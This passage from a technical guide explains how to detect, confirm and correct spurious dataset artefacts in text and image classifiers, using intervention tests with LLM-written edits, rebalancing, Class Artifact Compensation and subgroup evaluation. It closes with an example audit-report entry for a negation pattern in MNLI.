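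| Negation word in second sentence (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" (contradiction) | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The last pattern failed the test with BERT even though the average fall was almost as large as for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 edited pairs for it and put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of that size about two times in three. They still think the result is consistent with BERT not using the pattern, but it is about as consistent with BERT relying on it. Roughly 120 pairs would have given an 80% chance of detecting the effect at their threshold.

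The difference between the two models is better evidence. For three patterns, including the opposite absolutes, the same edits lowered BERT's probability by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. If the edits had only damaged the sentences or changed their meaning, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen by a similar amount. RoBERTa therefore serves as a control for these three patterns, but not for the six that affected both models.

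The nine confirmed patterns cannot be counted as nine separate artefacts, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a sentence pair together, and a single edit could count towards the effect of each. The researchers acknowledge that the measured effect is therefore an upper bound for any one pattern. In a second task, detecting toxic online comments, they confirmed all ten patterns when they removed them together. When they removed one pattern at a time, they could no longer confirm interjections for BERT.

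The toxicity results also show why a person still has to judge whether a pattern is legitimate, since the intervention test doesn't distinguish legitimate patterns from artefacts. The pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points for BERT, was the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot", which are a legitimate sign of toxicity. Religious keywords also raised the toxicity score, with an effect of 43 points, but their influence is much harder to justify.

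### What the sentiment test shows

In each of two collections of film reviews, the statistical stage selected ten patterns, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "stupid". Eight patterns in the first collection and five in the second had enough examples for the intervention, and Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed none of them. The average changes were 0.67 and 0.26 percentage points, respectively.

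They had expected this because sentiment words express what the task measures and therefore correlate with the label. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so if "superb" was removed, the praise had to remain in some other form. A model that responds equally to "superb" and to its replacement would show no change, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignores the words. The test shows that the model doesn't need these particular words, which is enough reason to leave them in the data.

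### Errors by the editor and the judge

UNMASK uses GPT-4o to write the edits and Qwen3-32B to check them. If an edit accidentally turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the model should lower its probability of "contradiction", and the test will wrongly count this correct response as reliance.

One human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits to measure how often an edit changes the correct label. The label was still right in 49 of 50 toxicity edits and 45 of 50 MNLI edits. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". But if 10% of the edits did change the correct label, and each lowered the probability by 70 points, they alone would lower the average by 7 points, which is nearly the whole effect of the negation words. The 15-point effect of shared words is safer because a 7-point fall would explain less than half of it.

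An error in the other direction appears in the researchers' own example. In the original sentence, no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows how to build it. In the edited version, they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation pattern as removed because "cannot" is not among its 21 words, but the sentence still contains a negation. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", such edits make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is. The instructions to GPT-4o had ruled out using synonyms that are not on the list.

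An editor and a judge from different companies are less likely to miss the same errors. An auditor should also add the control rewrites that keep the cue, which Ravuru and Srivastava don't report using, and have a person check a sample of edits for every pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava's full run for MNLI, including the edits, cost under $10. When they replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the discovery stage, it proposed nine of the ten original patterns.

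UNMASK can find only what a line of code can detect, so it would miss a bias towards certain topics or styles.

### Choosing how to correct the data

The right correction depends on how the artefact got into the data. The team should first fix any wrong labels, such as "wolf" on every snowy picture. Deleting the snowy pictures would discard the examples that could teach a model to tell huskies from wolves.

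If the labels are right, the simplest option is to delete the examples with the artefact and retrain. Anders and colleagues note that this also discards the valid evidence in those examples, which is a serious loss when the dataset is small. If 800 of the 1,000 pictures in a class have a stamp, only 200 would be left. Bareeva and colleagues point out that cleaning can also introduce a new bias. If all the pictures of racehorses came from the agency that used the stamp, the cleaned class would have no racehorses.

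Rebalancing keeps some stamped pictures but breaks the link between the stamp and the label by using equal numbers from every combination of class and artefact. The smallest combination therefore limits the size of the balanced set. If the other class has 9,000 pictures and 45 of them are stamped, the balanced set can have only 45 pictures from each of the four combinations, or 180 out of 10,000. Delzer and Bender add that having several artefacts or classes divides the data into even smaller groups. Giving more weight to the rare pictures avoids discarding the rest, but a large network may just memorise the rare ones.

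With enough data, rebalancing can work well. In the toxicity task, Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to form the groups and retrained only BERT's last layer. Accuracy in the worst of 16 combinations of label and demographic identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that an earlier study had achieved with hand-labelled groups. Overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MNLI, the same correction lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

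Masking means covering the artefact, for instance with a grey box over the stamp. If only one class has grey boxes, the box becomes the new artefact, so the team has to mask the same area at the same rate in every class. The team can instead paste the stamp onto pictures of other classes until it is equally common in all of them. This avoids reconstructing what was under the stamp, but it leaves other traces of the agency in the pictures.

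Collecting new data is expensive, but it is the only one of these corrections that can remove traces nobody has identified. It was necessary for Verma's news articles because the agency's house style was linked to the "real" label. The new examples have to break that link, which in this case means collecting real articles from other publishers and fake ones in a similar style.

A team that cannot retrain the model can correct its predictions instead. Matton and colleagues have a language model write a version of each input for every value of the cue, then average the classifier's outputs. If a biography gets 0.9 with "she" and 0.6 with "he", an equally weighted average gives 0.75 whichever pronoun the original used. They prove that, under their assumptions, an average with fixed weights ranks inputs as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, although the probabilities may be inaccurate.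 Each prediction needs several model calls, and someone must already know the cue.

### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues developed two ways to correct a trained model, which they call Class Artifact Compensation. Both can use the artefact's concept activation vector v. With v scaled to length 1, they replace each activation vector a by

h(a) = a − v (v · (a − z))

where z is a reference point. This gives every input the same position along v as z and changes nothing perpendicular to v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and z is (1, 1), the activation (3, 2) becomes (1, 2).

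In the augmentative form, z is the average of the examples with the artefact, so the formula makes any input look as if it has the artefact. The researchers apply it to a random share of the inputs from all classes and continue training the later layers. Since the artefact now appears in every class, it no longer helps to tell them apart. The researchers can also paste the artefact directly into pictures from all classes.

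In the projective form, z is the average of the examples without the artefact, so every input looks as if it lacks the artefact. The formula becomes an extra layer in the network, which needs no further training. This takes much less compute, but the model doesn't learn better features to replace the one it has lost.

Pasting worked well on the coloured digits. When every test digit had the artefact's colour, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%. After further training with 20% of every class coloured, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones. On ImageNet, each corrected network was compared with one that had the same amount of extra training on unmodified pictures. With a jigsaw pattern pasted onto every validation picture, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected one reached about 50%. For the garbage-truck watermark,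 which barely affects accuracy, the correction made little difference.

The evidence for the projective form is partly circular. In the network for skin photographs, the projection almost completely reversed the effect of shifting the activations along the plaster direction. But the researchers used the same vector to add and remove the artefact, so the projection would have undone the shift even if the vector had represented something else. They recognised this and used heatmaps to check what the vector represents. The coloured digits are a fairer test because the researchers added the colour to the images rather than to the activations. The projection improved accuracy on these images, while projecting out a random direction made it much worse.

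### Why projection can remove valid information

The projection is harmless only if all the valid features are perpendicular to v. If a valid feature's direction has a cosine of c with v, the projection leaves √(1 − c²) of its length. If c is 0.6, 80% of the length is left, and if c is 0.9, only 44% is left.

Bareeva and colleagues give the example of hurdles in horse pictures. Hurdles often have stripes, so removing the hurdle direction also weakens the network's response to stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses. A more exact direction would not fully solve this, because a feature can be an artefact for one class and valid evidence for another. They therefore apply the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a class associated with the artefact or a detector finds the artefact in the picture.

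The estimated direction v is often inaccurate. Bareeva and colleagues added artefacts to pictures and compared the resulting change in activations with two estimates of v. When v came from the weights of a linear classifier, as in the original method, its cosine similarity with that change was between 0.04 and 0.34. When v came from the covariance between the activations and the artefact's presence, which is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the artefact, the cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.82.

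Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE, a related projection method, to the film reviews to erase the directions of eight sentiment-word patterns that had failed the intervention test. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, because the model needed those directions to recognise sentiment. Seven other correction methods changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### Testing the corrected model

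A successful correction can look like a failure on the original test set. In the invented example with the marked images, the original model's recall was 90.2% overall but only 55% on unmarked images. Suppose the corrected model recognises 80% of the marked images and 80% of the unmarked ones. Its overall recall is then about ten points lower, although its recall on unmarked images, which resemble those from other sites, has risen by 25 points.

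The test set therefore needs the same treatment as the training data. If the team can't collect a clean test set, it should split the existing one by class and artefact and report each group separately. Each group must be large enough to estimate accuracy reliably. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 10 images and 3 with 200. The validation set needs the same split, or the team will choose the version of the model that makes best use of the artefact.

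A further test is to add the artefact to every test image and compare the model's score with its score on the unedited images. The test edits should come from a different process than the training edits, because a model can learn to recognise traces of the editing. For this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava used their edited sentences only for testing. After they retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups, the average effect of the confirmed MNLI patterns was 62% smaller.

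After retraining, the whole audit has to start again with explanations from the new model. A model that has lost one shortcut may rely on another that was less useful before, and Bareeva and colleagues cite evidence that retraining can increase reliance on unlabelled shortcuts. Any concept vectors also have to be recomputed, since retraining may have changed the directions they describe.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the correction method that asks a teacher about edited images, includes a measure for these repeated rounds. Delzer and Bender describe it as the share of prediction-changing edits that also changed the true class. If the teacher judges that 60 of 200 such edits changed the true class in one round and 150 of 200 did in the next, the share has risen from 30% to 75%, and the way the model distinguishes the class is closer to the teacher's. The measure doesn't require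 knowing which images contain the artefact, but it can't reveal a shortcut that the editing software never alters.

### What the audit report should record

Besides describing the search and how much of it people inspected, the report needs an entry for every candidate that reached testing, including those that failed. The entry should be exact enough for someone else to repeat the test. Here is one for the negation pattern and BERT, filled in from the results of Ravuru and Srivastava:

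| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The second sentence contains one of 21 listed words |
| Association on held-out data | Odds ratio 2.86 for "contradiction", coverage 31.6%, precision 53% |
| Errors where cue and label disagree | Passed |
| Edits | 421 sentence pairs, edited by GPT-4o and judged by Qwen3-32B |
| Human check of edits | One reviewer, 45 of 50 labels preserved across all ten patterns |
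| Control edits | None reported |
| Effect of removal | Average fall of 7.9 points, partly shared with other patterns |
| Reason for calling it illegitimate | Negation is logically independent of the relation between the sentences |
| Correction | Last layer retrained on balanced groups |
| Result | Average effect over all confirmed patterns down 62%, accuracy down 3.4 points |

The entry should also give the dataset and model versions, the name of the person who judged legitimacy, and each group's scores before and after correction. If a candidate failed the intervention test, the report should state the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. For the pattern with 27 edited pairs, that was a fall of about 15 points, so smaller effects are still possible.
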